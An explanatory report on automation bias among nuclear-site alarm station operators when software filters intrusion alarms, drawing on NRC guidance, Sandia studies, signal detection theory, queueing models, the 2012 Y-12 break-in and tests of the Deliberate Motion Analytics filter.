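# Automation bias in alarm station operators when machine learning filters the alarms

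## The alarm station and the alarm filter

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated aid's output more weight than the evidence warrants. Much of the early research on it concerned pilots, but the question now also arises at nuclear sites, where guards use a network of sensors to detect intruders. The sensors report to a guarded room, the central alarm station (CAS), where an operator judges what caused each alarm. The cause is nearly always harmless, such as rain or an animal. Engineers have therefore begun to add software, called an alarm filter, that removes, sorts or labels alarms before the operator sees them. Some alarm filters use machine learning, meaning that they derive their rules from examples instead of from a programmer's instructions.

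A filter takes over part of a judgement that the guard used to make alone, and its effect on the guard's remaining judgement is hard to measure. The open literature appears to contain no studies of working CAS operators who use a learned filter. Real intruders are also too rare for a site's own records to show much about whether anyone would catch one. The evidence therefore has to come from related jobs, such as flying, baggage screening and radiology, and from laboratory tasks. How well it applies to alarm stations depends on the details of the guard's work.

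### From sensor to response

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors, advises nuclear power plants on how to detect intruders. Its *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (1997), better known as Regulatory Guide 5.44, covers the alarms along a plant's boundary. A plant divides its boundary into segments, typically no more than 100 metres long, and gives each segment its own alarm. One common sensor is a microwave link, in which a transmitter at one end of the segment sends a beam to a receiver at the other. A body in the beam changes the energy that arrives, and the receiver raises an alarm. Other sensors rely on taut wires, buried cables, infrared beams or vibration in the fence.

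The NRC wants such a system to detect anyone weighing 35 kg or more, whether the person runs, walks, crawls, jumps or rolls. To test a segment, staff cross it 30 times at its weakest point, and the system should alarm every time. A sensor that detected only 90% of crossings would pass this test about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰), which fits the NRC's design goal of a 90% probability of detection with 95% confidence.

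Next the alarm has to reach a person. In February 2023 the NRC issued a draft revision of the guide, also titled *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (2023), which describes this stage in more detail. No final version appears to have followed. A signal appears on the monitors with a sound, and both continue until the operator stops them. The display shows the type of sensor, the location, and video frames from just before, during and just after the event. A secondary alarm station elsewhere on the site receives the same information at the same time.

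The operator then decides, usually from the video, what caused the alarm, a step security engineers call alarm assessment. If the frames show a person who should not be there, the operator calls the response force, tells it where to go and keeps it informed. If they show a rabbit, the operator records the cause and closes the alarm. Under federal regulations, an operator cannot change the status of a detection point without the knowledge and agreement of the operator in the other station, and the site must record every alarm, its cause and what the operators did about it.

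### Why the clock starts at detection

The chain is meant to get guards to the intruder in time. Bandlow, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of False and Nuisance Alarms on the Design Optimization*, set out the timeline that security engineers use. The first alarm sounds at time T0, the operator judges it valid at TA, and the response force interrupts the intruder at TI. An uninterrupted intruder would finish at TC, so the site succeeds if TI comes before TC. Fences, locks and walls help by delaying TC, but only if the intruder reaches them after the first alarm.

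In a hypothetical example, an intruder needs five minutes to reach the target and spends the first three cutting through a fence that no sensor covers. The alarm sounds with two minutes left. The response force needs 70 seconds to arrive, as Bandlow and colleagues assume, so the operator has 50 seconds to look at the video and decide. If the site adds another fence without sensors that takes ten minutes to cut, the operator still has 50 seconds, because the alarm still sounds with two minutes left. If the site instead moves the sensors to the outer side of the original fence, the operator has 230 seconds, because the alarm now sounds before the intruder spends three minutes cutting.

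Engineers express the outcome as a probability of interruption, the chance that the response force arrives while the intruder still has some way to go. A course chapter on evaluating security designs, *Evaluating the Physical Protection System Design* (2007), pairs it with a probability of neutralization, the chance that the force then stops the intruder. An alarm filter bears mainly on interruption, and it enters through the standard formula for detection:

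P<sub>D</sub> = P<sub>S</sub> × P<sub>A</sub>

The probability of detection is the product of P<sub>S</sub>, the probability that a sensor picks up the intruder, and P<sub>A</sub>, the probability that the operator correctly assesses the resulting alarm. If P<sub>S</sub> is 0.9 and P<sub>A</sub> is 0.6, the lowest value of P<sub>A</sub> that Bandlow and colleagues try, the probability of detection is 0.54. With a perfect operator, it would be 0.9. Software between the sensor and the operator adds a third factor to the product.

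Bandlow and colleagues object that P<sub>A</sub> covers only accuracy. It has no term for an operator who ignores an alarm or is still busy with the previous one. They therefore treat alarms as customers in a queue. Each takes an average of 45 seconds to assess, plus one second to switch from other work and a "trust delay" of up to 20 seconds if the system has raised too many false alarms. They had no data on real operators and call these inputs notional, so their results show a mechanism but are little guide to the size of the effect at any actual site.

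An operator's wait rises steeply with the number of alarms. Without any trust delay, their queueing formula and inputs give a lone operator with 960 alarms a day an average wait of about 24 seconds before he can look at a new one. At 1,800 alarms a day the wait is about nine minutes, and at 1,920 the queue never clears. In their model of a site with 272 sensors at the most sensitive setting, the probability of interruption fell to zero with one operator, while teams of three to five coped. Sites that cannot hire more operators therefore have a motive to buy a filter. Overload of this kind was part of the background to the 2012 break-in at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee.

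### What "detection" and "false alarm" mean

The US Department of Energy (DOE) and the NRC use "detection" somewhat differently. The formula above comes from the tradition of Sandia National Laboratories, which works for the DOE, the owner of the country's nuclear weapons plants. In that usage, an alarm counts as a detection only after someone has assessed it. In the NRC's tests, the word usually refers to the sensor, and staff count a successful detection when a tester crosses the segment and the system alarms. In the NRC draft, likewise, a "sensor detection" generates the alarm, and assessment follows to find its cause.

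Comparing the documents shows this difference in habit, but the NRC is not consistent about it. Later in the same draft, when discussing the effectiveness of the whole system, the NRC counts both sensing and assessment as detection. So does *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual* (Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor, 2007), a Sandia manual for companies applying to the NRC for reactor licences. The ambiguity can still mislead, because a site with the 0.9 sensor and the 0.6 operator can truthfully report 90% detection if it counts sensing alone, or 54% if it also counts assessment. Vendors who claim that a filter does not reduce detection also need to say which sense they mean.

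The NRC draft does test how well operators themselves identify what they see, at sites that rely on low-light cameras. Staff arrange a scene out of the operator's sight with a person, a dummy, a stand-in for a tumbleweed or a rabbit, or nothing at all. The operator has five seconds to identify what is there, and the goal is again 90% accuracy at 95% confidence, four times a year. This comes close to measuring P<sub>A</sub> directly, but it overstates it because an operator who knows that a test is on expects to find something.

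In its 1997 guide, the NRC defines a false alarm as "an alarm generated without an apparent cause". A nuisance alarm comes from "an identified input" that is no threat, such as a deer in the beam. The design goal is at most one of each per zone per day. For a three-kilometre perimeter in 100-metre zones, that allows up to 60 false and nuisance alarms a day, or one every 24 minutes on average. The 2023 draft keeps both definitions and the goal.

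Under these definitions, an alarm can be classed as nuisance rather than false only after someone has established its cause. When a filter labels an alarm "animal", it therefore also moves the alarm from the false to the nuisance category in the site's statistics, whether or not the label is correct.

The NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* calls the 1997 text "technically out of date", partly because new technologies need different approaches to testing and acceptance.

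### What the operator is trying to do

In *Human Factors in Security*, a 2018 Sandia paper, Speed, Woo and colleagues object that evaluations of security systems often stop at the console, and they tried to describe the operator's work as well. They used goal-directed task analysis, which identifies the goals of a job, the decisions those goals require, and the information each decision needs. The analyst reads the manuals and procedures, interviews people who have done the work, arranges the findings in a hierarchy, and asks the same people to correct it.

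The analysis produced a single overall goal for the alarm station: "Act as eyes, ears, triage, and communications center for facility and responding forces". Under this goal were 10 sub-goals, 12 critical decisions and 63 separate pieces of information that the operators said they needed for those decisions. *Physical Security Operators and Cognitive Science* (Speed, Woo and colleagues, 2018), a set of slides on the same work, reduces this to three main roles: finding the cause of each alarm, passing the right information to the right people, and directing the response until an incident commander takes over in the field. The count of 63 deserves some caution because it seems to rest on interviews with only two experts, and another pair might have given a different list. It still seems safe to say that the job involves much more than identifying a deer in a picture.

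The most useful finding concerns two items on the list that both experts wanted, the exact location of each alarm and the type of sensor. Speed and colleagues concluded that these mattered because they helped show whether recent alarms, taken together, traced a path from the perimeter towards something worth attacking. Wind and rain should set off sensors at random across the site, an animal should leave a wandering track, and a person with a purpose should leave a track towards a target. A console that only mapped locations would fill with points, whereas one that also showed how long ago each alarm occurred would let the operator see any track.

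So the operators were reading patterns across alarms as well as judging them one by one. A filter that scores each alarm separately may be right about nearly all of them and still remove the two or three faint ones that would have formed a line with the others.

In the same paper, researchers watched the developer of the alarm interface try to follow the site's standard procedure while several alarms came in quickly. The procedure required the operator to acknowledge every alarm and enter its cause through a series of pull-down menus and check boxes. The menus overwhelmed the developer almost at once, and while busy classifying alarms, he or she was not assessing whether the site was under attack. This was one person on one occasion, and a developer is not a trained guard, but the developer must have known the menus at least as well as anyone. The procedure and the interface each made sense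 alone, and the problem came from combining them.

Sandia later applied the method to a portable alarm system. *Intrusion Detection System Alarm Station Operator Interface Improvements* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2019) reports that the team had to weigh operators' needs against customer requirements and differences between settings, which limited how many of the recommendations it could carry out.

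### Three things a filter can do

Alarm filtering predates machine learning. The NRC's 1997 guide includes electric-field sensors with extra signal processing to distinguish people from nuisance sources, and fibre-optic sensors that let the user set how strong, long and frequent a disturbance must be to count as an alarm. An engineer can write down such settings, and in its 2023 draft the NRC asks sites to record them and justify later changes. The equivalent record for a learned filter would be a large set of numbers fitted to past examples, and a reviewer could tell very little from them about which alarms the filter will drop in future.

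Filters differ most in what they leave on the operator's screen. In a stormy hour, a station might receive 40 alarms, 38 caused by rain and wind, one by a deer, and one by a person crawling under the microwave beam.

A filter that suppresses alarms removes them before the operator sees them. If it works as intended, the screen shows the crawler and perhaps the deer. If it has mistaken the crawler for rain, the screen shows a deer or nothing, as it might on any quiet night. A real threat that the filter suppresses or labels harmless is a filter miss, and when the threat is suppressed, the operator sees no sign of it. The site may store the suppressed alarms for later study, which helps an investigator but not the guard on shift. Read literally, the federal rule about keeping a record of every alarm that sounds may not cover an alarm that software removed beforehand.

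Ranking keeps all 40 alarms on the screen but changes their order, so the operator can in principle still find the crawler. But if the filter puts that alarm in thirtieth place and each alarm takes 45 seconds, an operator working down the list reaches it after nearly 22 minutes. Even if he then assesses it perfectly, he has missed the intruder, who needed only five minutes in the timeline above.

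Labelling keeps all the alarms and attaches a suggested cause, such as "rain" or "animal", to each clip. The crawler's clip might carry the wrong label. The screen shows everything the operator needs to correct the mistake, but correcting it is difficult because he reads the label before or while he looks at the picture.

A product can combine these methods, for example by dropping alarms that score below a threshold, ranking the rest and labelling those at the top. The combination matters for any claim about human oversight because operators can overrule a label or a rank but cannot respond to an alarm the filter has dropped.

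### Omission, commission and the arithmetic of missing

Researchers on automation bias distinguish two kinds of error. An error of omission is a failure to act because the aid gave no warning. An error of commission is acting on the aid's wrong advice despite contrary evidence. In the stormy hour, an operator who sees arms and legs in the clip but closes the alarm because the filter labeled it "animal" commits an error of commission, even though the result is that nobody responds. He commits an error of omission if the filter suppresses the alarm, a patrol reports a cut fence by radio, and he does not act on the report because his console is quiet.

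Without the radio call, the operator would have had nothing to notice, so the miss would have been entirely the filter's error and retraining him would not help. Experimenters with flight simulators can count omissions because they control what the other instruments show. An alarm station gives the operator far fewer independent cues, and fewer remain as the filter suppresses more alarms.

Agreeing with a filter is not in itself a bias. If the filter's "animal" label is right 999 times in 1,000 and the clip shows only a grey smudge, accepting the label is good judgement. Whether an operator is biased depends on how their decision compares with what a careful person would conclude from the label and the clip together.

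Signal detection theory supplies a way of measuring this. It treats each assessment as a choice between "threat" and "no threat", which gives four possible results. Saying "threat" to a real intruder is a hit, and failing to is a miss. Saying "threat" when there is none is a false alarm, in a sense that has nothing to do with the NRC's alarm of unknown cause. The remaining case is a correct rejection. Two numbers then summarise the observer. Sensitivity, written d′, expresses how well he tells intruders from harmless causes. The response criterion, written c, expresses how much evidence he demands before he says "threat". With H for the hit rate, F for the false alarm rate and z for the function that turns a proportion into a distance on the bell curve:

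d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

According to slides by Speed and colleagues, a positive c means a leaning towards "no target" and a negative c means a leaning towards "threat".

The invented figures below show one operator judging 100 clips with an intruder and 100 without, first as a newcomer and then after a year in which every alarm has been harmless.

| | Newcomer | After a year |
|---|---|---|
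| Hits, out of 100 intruder clips | 84 | 50 |
| Misses | 16 | 50 |
| False alarms, out of 100 harmless clips | 16 | 2 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.99 | 2.05 |
| Criterion c | 0.00 | 1.03 |

The operator can still tell intruders from other causes of alarms about as well as before (d′ has barely changed), but he now wants more evidence before he calls out a response. As a result, he misses half of the intruders the sensor detects, up from one in six. If the sensor detects intruders with probability 0.9, the overall probability of detection, as DOE defines it, falls from about 0.76 to 0.45.

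Intruders hardly ever come to a real site, so its supervisor can't fill in the top two rows from experience. In daily work the supervisor sees mainly the false alarms, as needless calls to the response force, and by that measure the operator has improved from 16 to 2.

A filter can change either d′ or c. A label that carries information the video lacks should raise the combined d′ of operator and software, while one that the operator has merely learned to expect may only shift c in the direction the label points. Better cameras or training may raise a low d′, but they will do little for an operator who sees well and has stopped expecting anyone to be there.

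## The 2012 break-in at Y-12

Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, broke into the Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the United States processes and stores uranium for nuclear weapons. They got past a boundary fence that had no sensors and cut through three more fences around the Highly Enriched Uranium Materials Facility, which holds most of the country's bomb-grade uranium. They spray-painted slogans on the building, splashed it with human blood and hit it with a hammer. No guard saw them until they had cut all three inner fences.

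Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012. As far as the public record shows, no software filtered its alarms, so the case shows how guards behaved when they handled every alarm from a sensor system that produced many false ones. People who favour filters can fairly cite it, but false alarms were only one of several causes of the security failure.

### What the guards did with the alarms

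The fullest public account is the Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), published a month after the event. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the DOE that runs the weapons plants. How long the guards delayed and how long the activists needed to cut the fences remain classified, so outsiders cannot work out the full timeline from the first alarm until guards interrupted the activists.

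According to the Times Free Press, B&W Y-12, the contractor that operated the plant, told the government that the activists had set off three different types of alarm, which together "suggested a pathway was being followed". The two experts in Sandia's task analysis wanted their console to reveal this pattern. Daniel Poneman, the deputy energy secretary, told a U.S. House hearing that several sensors going off should have brought guards to the spot within one or two minutes.

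The guards knew at once that several alarms had gone off at the uranium building, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. An officer at a post inside the building, beside the point of entry, checked the area with a pan-tilt-zoom camera. The camera showed two of the activists, already through the outermost fence and cutting the next one, but the officer did not notice them. Another officer silenced a local alarm without looking out through the gun port or the viewing glass.

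Guards also heard the hammering and took it for maintenance work. They told the inspectors that crews often arrived at night without notice. Plant officials said that night work went through an approval process that included the guard force, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two accounts. The first officer to drive up noticed the activists only when they walked over to his vehicle to surrender, and he stayed in the vehicle for a while to take a phone call from a supervisor.

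In signal detection terms, these were misses, even though the intruders could be seen or heard. The hammering is the oddest miss because no sensor was involved, so nobody could blame a faulty alarm. The guards assumed a harmless explanation and did not check it.

### The dead camera and its substitutes

A fixed camera covering the place where the activists cut through had been out of service for about six months. NNSA procedures called for fixed cameras to assess alarms, partly because an intruder can watch a moving camera and stay out of its view. Y-12's guards believed that a movable camera was acceptable, and they had few alternatives while the fixed one was not working. According to AIP, the American Institute of Physics, two cameras were inoperable that night. One only needed to be switched back on, and technicians repaired the other in 24 hours.

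The cameras were easy to repair, and the delay came from how the plant ranked its equipment. Y-12 classed cameras as "security significant", one step below "critical", whereas at least one other weapons plant, Pantex in Texas, classed them as critical. The Department of Energy (DOE) wanted repairs to critical equipment to begin within 24 hours. Y-12's periodic tests were also inadequate, because testers checked only that a device was sending a signal, not that its other functions worked. One of those functions, which the inspectors did not name, had failed, and nobody knew when. The DOE Office of Inspector General thought it likely that this function would have detected the activists immediately after they entered the security zone.

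Instead of repairing broken equipment, the plant relied on substitutes called compensatory measures. The usual one was to send an officer to look in person when an alarm sounded in an area without a working camera. In written answers in the House Armed Services Committee's *Y-12 Intrusion* (2013), the NNSA's Neile Miller said these measures lasted because they often cost the contractor less than repairs, and because the team that assigned them considered each case separately rather than the broader effect. Officials received a daily list of degraded equipment, but nobody assessed the combined effect of the outages. Officers often weren't told at the start of a shift that a camera was out, and learned of it only when they tried to use it.

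These measures work poorly when the false alarm rate is high. With a working camera, an operator can dismiss an alarm caused by a squirrel in perhaps 45 seconds, but without one the guards have to send a patrol, and they will soon look for reasons not to. The dead camera also raises the recorded false alarm rate, because an alarm that nobody can trace to the squirrel counts as a false alarm instead of a nuisance alarm.

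Management had weakened other defences too. One company maintained the cameras and sensors while another employed the guards. During construction, the NNSA had dropped an additional barrier meant to delay intruders at the uranium building, and the guard contractor had ended nightly interior patrols because of budget pressure. Federal staff on site believed they could no longer make the contractor repair anything. Members of Congress called this arrangement "eyes on, hands off" in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *DOE Management and Oversight of Its Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013). The operating contractor had earned an "excellent" rating for security for the year before the break-in.

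In May 2012, two months before the break-in, a DOE review concluded that Y-12's systems gave a high probability of detecting intruders. The inspector general did not dispute this but pointed out that the reviewers had looked only at the alarm system. They had in effect measured P<sub>S</sub>, the sensors' share of detection. On the night of the break-in the sensors did detect the intruders, and the failures came afterwards, in assessment and response.

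### How much the false alarms explain

Gregory Friedman, the inspector general, told the House hearing that Y-12 had "a huge number of false alarms" from "critters and squirrels", and that in his view the guards had become somewhat numb to them. Representative Loretta Sanchez put the rate at hundreds a day, but no official daily count seems to be public. According to POGO, a watchdog group that cited the *Washington Post*, investigators had warned at least two years earlier about sensors that gave false alarms and cameras that did not work.

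Retellings overstate the evidence that false alarms changed the guards' behaviour. The evidence consists mainly of Friedman's remark and a senior NNSA official's opinion that overused compensatory measures, "coupled with issues with false alarms", may have made the guards complacent. No guard in the inspectors' account gives false alarms as a reason for what he did.

Still, false alarms are a plausible explanation for the silenced local alarm and the slow dispatch. They explain the missed video image less well, because that officer did look. They do not explain the unrepaired camera, the missing barrier or the conduct of the first officer on the scene.

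If the sensors had been quiet on most nights and the camera still dead, a cluster of alarms beside the uranium building before dawn would have stood out, and someone would probably have sent a patrol. If the false alarms had continued but the camera had worked, the operator would have had a picture of people cutting a fence. Either change might have been enough. A clear rule to send a patrol whenever adjacent sensors alarm together might also have worked. After the break-in, an NNSA official wrote that the plant's plans for responding to multiple alarms were inadequate, as Oak Ridge Today reported.

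### A new alarm system that raised more alarms

At the time of the break-in, Y-12 was replacing its old alarm system with Argus, which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had designed as a common system for NNSA sites. Schneider (2014), in *At Oak Ridge*, reported the NNSA's statement that Argus received every alarm during the break-in. He also summarised the contractor's defence, which was that Argus had become fully operational only in May 2012, that it relied on text where the old system had an easier touch screen, and that the operator on duty that night was still adjusting to it. The operators' instructions for responding to alarms still predated Argus. The contractor had reason to blame the software because it was trying to keep its contract, but auditors later confirmed much of its complaint.

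The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015) reports that false and nuisance alarms rose by nearly 25% when the site switched to Argus. To save money, the project had kept the old sensors and wiring cabinets, and Argus was more sensitive to their signals than the previous system had been. Judging by the dates, the increase must have come shortly before or around the time of the break-in, so the guards may have been dealing with even more of these alarms than the already high number they were used to.

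The plant then worked to reduce false and nuisance alarms, and *Y-12 security update outlines improvements since July 28 intrusion* (Huotari, 2013) quotes its claim of a "significant reduction." The auditors calculated that these still made up more than 35% of the alarms that operators handled in an average month from May 2012 to July 2014. The number could have fallen significantly and still produced that average. Operators told the auditors that the repeated distractions kept them from working efficiently.

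Intruders can't have caused the remaining 65% or so of the alarms either. Presumably most came from authorised door openings, tests and maintenance, though the auditors did not break them down. If so, a filter that removed every false and nuisance alarm would still have left the operators with nearly two thirds of the alarms.

The auditors also found site maps cluttered with parking lots, which slowed operators down, and location labels that did not match the ones operators knew. By October 2011, before the system change began, the list of known problems had reached almost 200, of which 36 were critical to how the system worked. The project manager put them off until Argus was running, and someone asked security officials not to raise them at the daily project meetings. A filter would be introduced under the same kind of conditions, with old sensors and a deadline. The auditors recommended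 repairing or replacing the components that caused the alarms, which a site can do without a filter.

### The cry-wolf effect

People respond less to alarms after repeated false ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz published a book about it in 1984. In his experiments he warned volunteers of an electric shock and then called it off, and the next warning frightened them less. Bandlow and colleagues review later work and report that when alarms are often wrong, people respond to them more slowly and to fewer of them, and in extreme cases switch them off. In a study of fault management by Moray, Inagaki and Itoh, trust fell most once the system's reliability dropped below 90%.

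James Bliss and others studied the effect by giving people a main task, interrupting it with alarms, and controlling what share of the alarms were true. Most participants settled into probability matching, responding to about the same share of alarms as were true. For example, if 80% of the alarms are true, someone who does this responds to about 80% of them.

Answering alarms only as often as they tend to be real is a poor strategy, though it sounds reasonable. If 80% of alarms are real and an operator answers 80% of them without being able to tell which are real, he makes the right choice 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 for the real alarms he answers, plus 0.2 × 0.2 for the false ones he ignores). He would be right 80% of the time if he answered every alarm. When only 10% of alarms are real, an operator who answers 10% of them catches one real alarm in ten. That may be acceptable in an experiment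 where ignoring an alarm loses a few points, but at a nuclear site a missed intruder matters far more than a wasted minute, and the operator should check every alarm.

These numbers do not apply directly to an alarm station. True alarms have to be fairly common in experiments, or participants would never see one in an hour's session. At a real site, intruders cause close to none of the alarms, and an operator who responded only as often as alarms were real would ignore nearly all of them. Operators evidently don't do that, because looking at alarms is their job and supervisors can see whether they do it. They probably take less care instead, glancing more briefly or clicking "animal" out of habit. A guard who silences an alarm without looking out of the window has responded to it without checking its cause. The rarity of intruders would tend to make operators less careful even if the sensors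 had a perfect reputation.

False alarms at a perimeter may also affect trust differently from those in the laboratory, where a false alarm usually means that the device was wrong. An operator at a perimeter who sees a deer on the video knows that the sensor worked, and he may go on trusting it. When the camera is dead he gets no such reassurance, so the two problems at Y-12 would have made each other worse.

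### One, two and three operators

Mistrust is one way in which false alarms do harm, and simple overload is another. The model that Bandlow and colleagues built at Sandia allows for both. At 45 seconds an alarm, one operator can assess at most 1,920 in 24 hours (86,400 seconds divided by 45). The queue becomes a problem well before that limit because alarms do not arrive at even intervals. The model treats them as random and independent, takes them in order of arrival, and for one operator gives an average wait of roughly

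W ≈ ½ (1 + C²) × S × ρ / (1 − ρ)

Here S is the time needed for each alarm, ρ is the fraction of the day the operator is busy, and C describes how much assessment times vary. In the model, C is 0.1 and S is 46 seconds. As ρ approaches 1, the last term grows without limit. A longer formula covers several operators who share one queue. The table applies these formulas to a range of alarm rates, and its figures do not account for mistrust.

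| Alarms a day | Average wait, one operator | Two operators | Three operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 272 | 4 seconds | under 1 second | under 1 second |
| 960 | 24 seconds | 2 seconds | under 1 second |
| 1,800 | 9 minutes | 7 seconds | 1 second |
| 2,720 | never clears | 26 seconds | 3 seconds |

The lowest and highest rates come from the model's 272-sensor site, where each sensor produces between one and ten alarms a day. That number rises with the square of the sensor's probability of detection. Making the sensors more sensitive to catch more intruders therefore also produces more nuisance alarms, and whether this is worthwhile depends on how many people are watching.

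With three operators, turning up the sensors always raised the probability of interruption, which reached 0.9992 in the best design. With one operator, the probability rose at first and then fell to zero. The results for two operators were in between. Their longer processing times lowered the highest probability they could reach, but it did not collapse unless the model also treated them as distrustful.

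The previous section's example, in which the operator has 50 seconds to decide, helps show why the drop is so steep. At 960 alarms a day, a lone operator takes 70 seconds on average to reach a verdict, with 24 spent waiting and 46 assessing, so the force arrives about 20 seconds too late. A second operator cuts the average by 22 seconds, and the force arrives with two seconds to spare. Moving the sensors outward gives the operator five minutes. A lone operator then copes easily with 960 alarms a day but fails at 1,800, where the average wait alone is longer than the whole attack.

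The model's trust delay rises in steps with the number of alarms a day: none up to 960, 10 seconds per alarm between 960 and 1,920, and 20 seconds above that. For a lone operator, crossing the first threshold roughly doubles the average wait, from 24 seconds to 47. At the highest rate, 2,720 alarms a day, two operators who need 66 seconds for each alarm can clear only about 2,600, and their probability of interruption falls sharply. Three or more operators have enough spare time that the delay has no effect.

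These delays are notional, like the model's other inputs, because Bandlow and colleagues judged the tasks in the published studies too unlike alarm station work to supply realistic numbers. The delay represents a mild form of mistrust, in which the operator hesitates and then assesses the alarm as accurately as ever. Bandlow and colleagues left for future work the case of an operator who silences an alarm without assessing it, as the officer at Y-12 did.

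Two other simplifications have opposite effects. The model adds the average wait to every response, but at 960 alarms a day a lone operator is free about half the time and can respond to an intruder's alarm immediately, so the real decline would be more gradual than the modelled one. The model also leaves out bursts of alarms. Wind and rain set off many sensors together, and an adversary may be able to set them off on purpose, so an operator can be overwhelmed for an hour even at a site with a modest daily total.

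If "hundreds" of false alarms at Y-12 meant 300 a day, and they made up 35% of the total, as in the later audit, the station would have had about 860 alarms a day. At that rate, the model gives an average wait of about 20 seconds even with a single operator, and its bands imply that he would have trusted the system completely. Unless the true count was much higher, the queue contributed little to the failure, and the guards' response had dulled at an alarm rate that is harmless in the model.

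### The case for a filter

In this model, a filter shortens waits just as extra staff would. If it removed three quarters of the 2,720 daily alarms, a lone operator would handle 680 a day with an average wait of about 13 seconds, half the wait with two operators and no filter. In one of the model's designs, the version with five operators costs $10 million more over ten years than the version with four.

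A better argument for a filter is that sites without one can reduce nuisance alarms in ways that also reduce detection. They can turn the sensors down, or leave an area without sensors, as one of the model's cheaper designs does around its fences. Suppose a site lowers its sensors' probability of detection from 0.9 to 0.6, which by the model's formula cuts alarms by more than half. If the site instead kept the 0.9 setting and added a filter, it would detect more intruders as long as the filter passed more than two thirds of the alarms they caused (0.6 ÷ 0.9). Any filter worth buying should do that easily. A guard who silences alarms without checking them is also filtering, and nobody has measured how many intruders he lets through.

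To help in a break-in like this one, a filter would have to preserve the kind of track that the activists left across several alarms. Deliberate Motion Analytics, a filter built for nuclear sites, attempts this. A filter that judged by video would also need working cameras, and one that learned from examples would need a trustworthy record of past alarms. At a plant like Y-12 in 2012, an alarm that a guard had silenced without looking could have gone into that record as harmless.

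## Deliberate Motion Analytics, a filter built for nuclear sites

Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA) is software that combines signals from radar, video and other sensors and raises an alarm only when something seems to be moving purposefully towards the site. Sandia developed it with Management Sciences, a small company in Albuquerque, and has tried it out at several US nuclear plants. *Advanced Sensor Fusion Using Low-Cost Sensors for Dramatic Physical Security Cost Reduction* (Blemel, 2024) traces DMA back to a filter for nuisance and false alarms. In the paper's diagram, the sensors feed DMA, which feeds the alarm station. DMA suppresses the thousands of raw signals, so the operator receives only the few alarms it issues.

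The published results cover only the sensors and the software.

### From single points to tracks

A traditional perimeter sensor covers a strip one to six feet deep and raises an alarm at a single point, which gives little basis for telling a footstep from a gust of wind. *VMD fused radar* (Russell, Small and colleagues, 2018), a Sandia patent, describes an early form of the solution. It combines radar with video motion detection (VMD), software that flags the parts of a picture that change from one frame to the next. Both watch the whole space between two fences, which can be 30 to 130 feet wide, and a person crossing it leaves a trail of 5 to 100 alarm points.

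A first layer of software sorts these points into tracks. One of its tools, the Kalman filter, predicts where a moving object will be next and corrects the prediction when the next reading arrives. Another, multi-hypothesis tracking, keeps several explanations open at once. Suppose the radar reports a point at the outer fence, then one a metre further in, then one four metres to the side. The first two could be a walker and the third a bush, or all three could be bushes. The software keeps both explanations and rescores them when the next point arrives. *A Novel Architecture for Intrusion Detection Based On "Deliberate Motion Analytics"* (Russell, Stern and Blemel, 2022) presents this postponement as a strength because it avoids premature decisions.

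Waiting also uses up time that the guards need. The slowest walker in Sandia's tests moves at one foot per second and takes about 33 seconds to cover ten metres. If the software needed ten metres of track before raising an alarm, the wait would take most of the 50 seconds that the operator had in the first section's example. Sandia addresses this by aiming the sensors beyond the fence, so that tracking begins earlier.

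A second layer judges whether a track belongs to an intruder, using a dynamic Bayesian network, a model that updates a probability as evidence comes in over time. The evidence includes the number of points, their speed and direction, and whether one sensor or both reported them. As an example with invented numbers, suppose one track in 10,000 comes from a person, and each new point on a steady line towards the inner fence is five times as likely to come from a person as from the wind. After four such points, the odds are still 16 to 1 against a person. After six they are about 1.6 to 1 in favour, and after eight about 39 to 1.

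With the same numbers, the filter could miss a crawler whom rocks hide from the radar for most of the way. The track might have only four points, and the software would go on treating it as weather. The sum also assumes that each point is independent evidence, which is false for a camera on a swaying tower because one gust moves the whole picture.

The patent also describes how to combine the two sensors. An "and" rule, which requires both sensors to report the same spot, removes most nuisance alarms but misses any intruder that either sensor misses. An "or" rule, which requires a report from only one sensor, catches more intruders but also raises more nuisance alarms from animals such as rabbits. With two sensors that each catch 90% of intruders and fail independently, "and" would catch 81% and "or" 99%. DMA switches between the rules, so the radar can maintain a track alone when, for example,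 the sun blinds the camera.

It is hard to tell how much of DMA is machine learning. *Performance of DMA Fused Radar and Video* (Russell, 2021) lists machine learning among the methods, whereas *Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors* (Russell, 2026) names Bayesian techniques, clustering and multi-hypothesis tracking. DMA seems to be largely a model that engineers designed, perhaps with some parts fitted to data. Another Sandia project, described in *Physical Security Assessment Using Temporal Machine Learning* (Sahakian, Verzi and colleagues), relies much more on learning. It combines a neural network that classifies single video frames with learned models that judge the sequence. An engineer can at least read DMA's rule that a track must head for the inner fence.

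### The test results

Russell (2023) presented four trials in *Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA)* at the NRC's annual conference. The desert count in the table comes from his 2021 slides.

| Trial | Length | Alarms from the sensors | Alarms that DMA passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-fence perimeter, July to December 2015 | 6 months | over 150,000 | 1 |
| Desert ground beyond the fence | 28 hours | 158,599 | 0 |
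| D.C. Cook plant, Lake Michigan, early 2022 | 61 hours | thousands, from radar | none from weather or waves, but too many from wildlife |
| Waterford plant, Louisiana, August 2022 | 15 days | thousands from rain, hundreds from birds | none from rain, under one a day from birds |

The 2023 slides give "over 150,000" alarms for both the first and second trials. This looks like a copying error, but the two totals may happen to be similar. Russell's 2021 count supports the desert figure, with 15,388 radar alarms and 143,211 video alarms in 28 hours, a total of 158,599. The 2015 figure has no breakdown, but it averages about 815 alarms a day, which is plausible given that the same kind of equipment produced about 5,000 on one rainy day.

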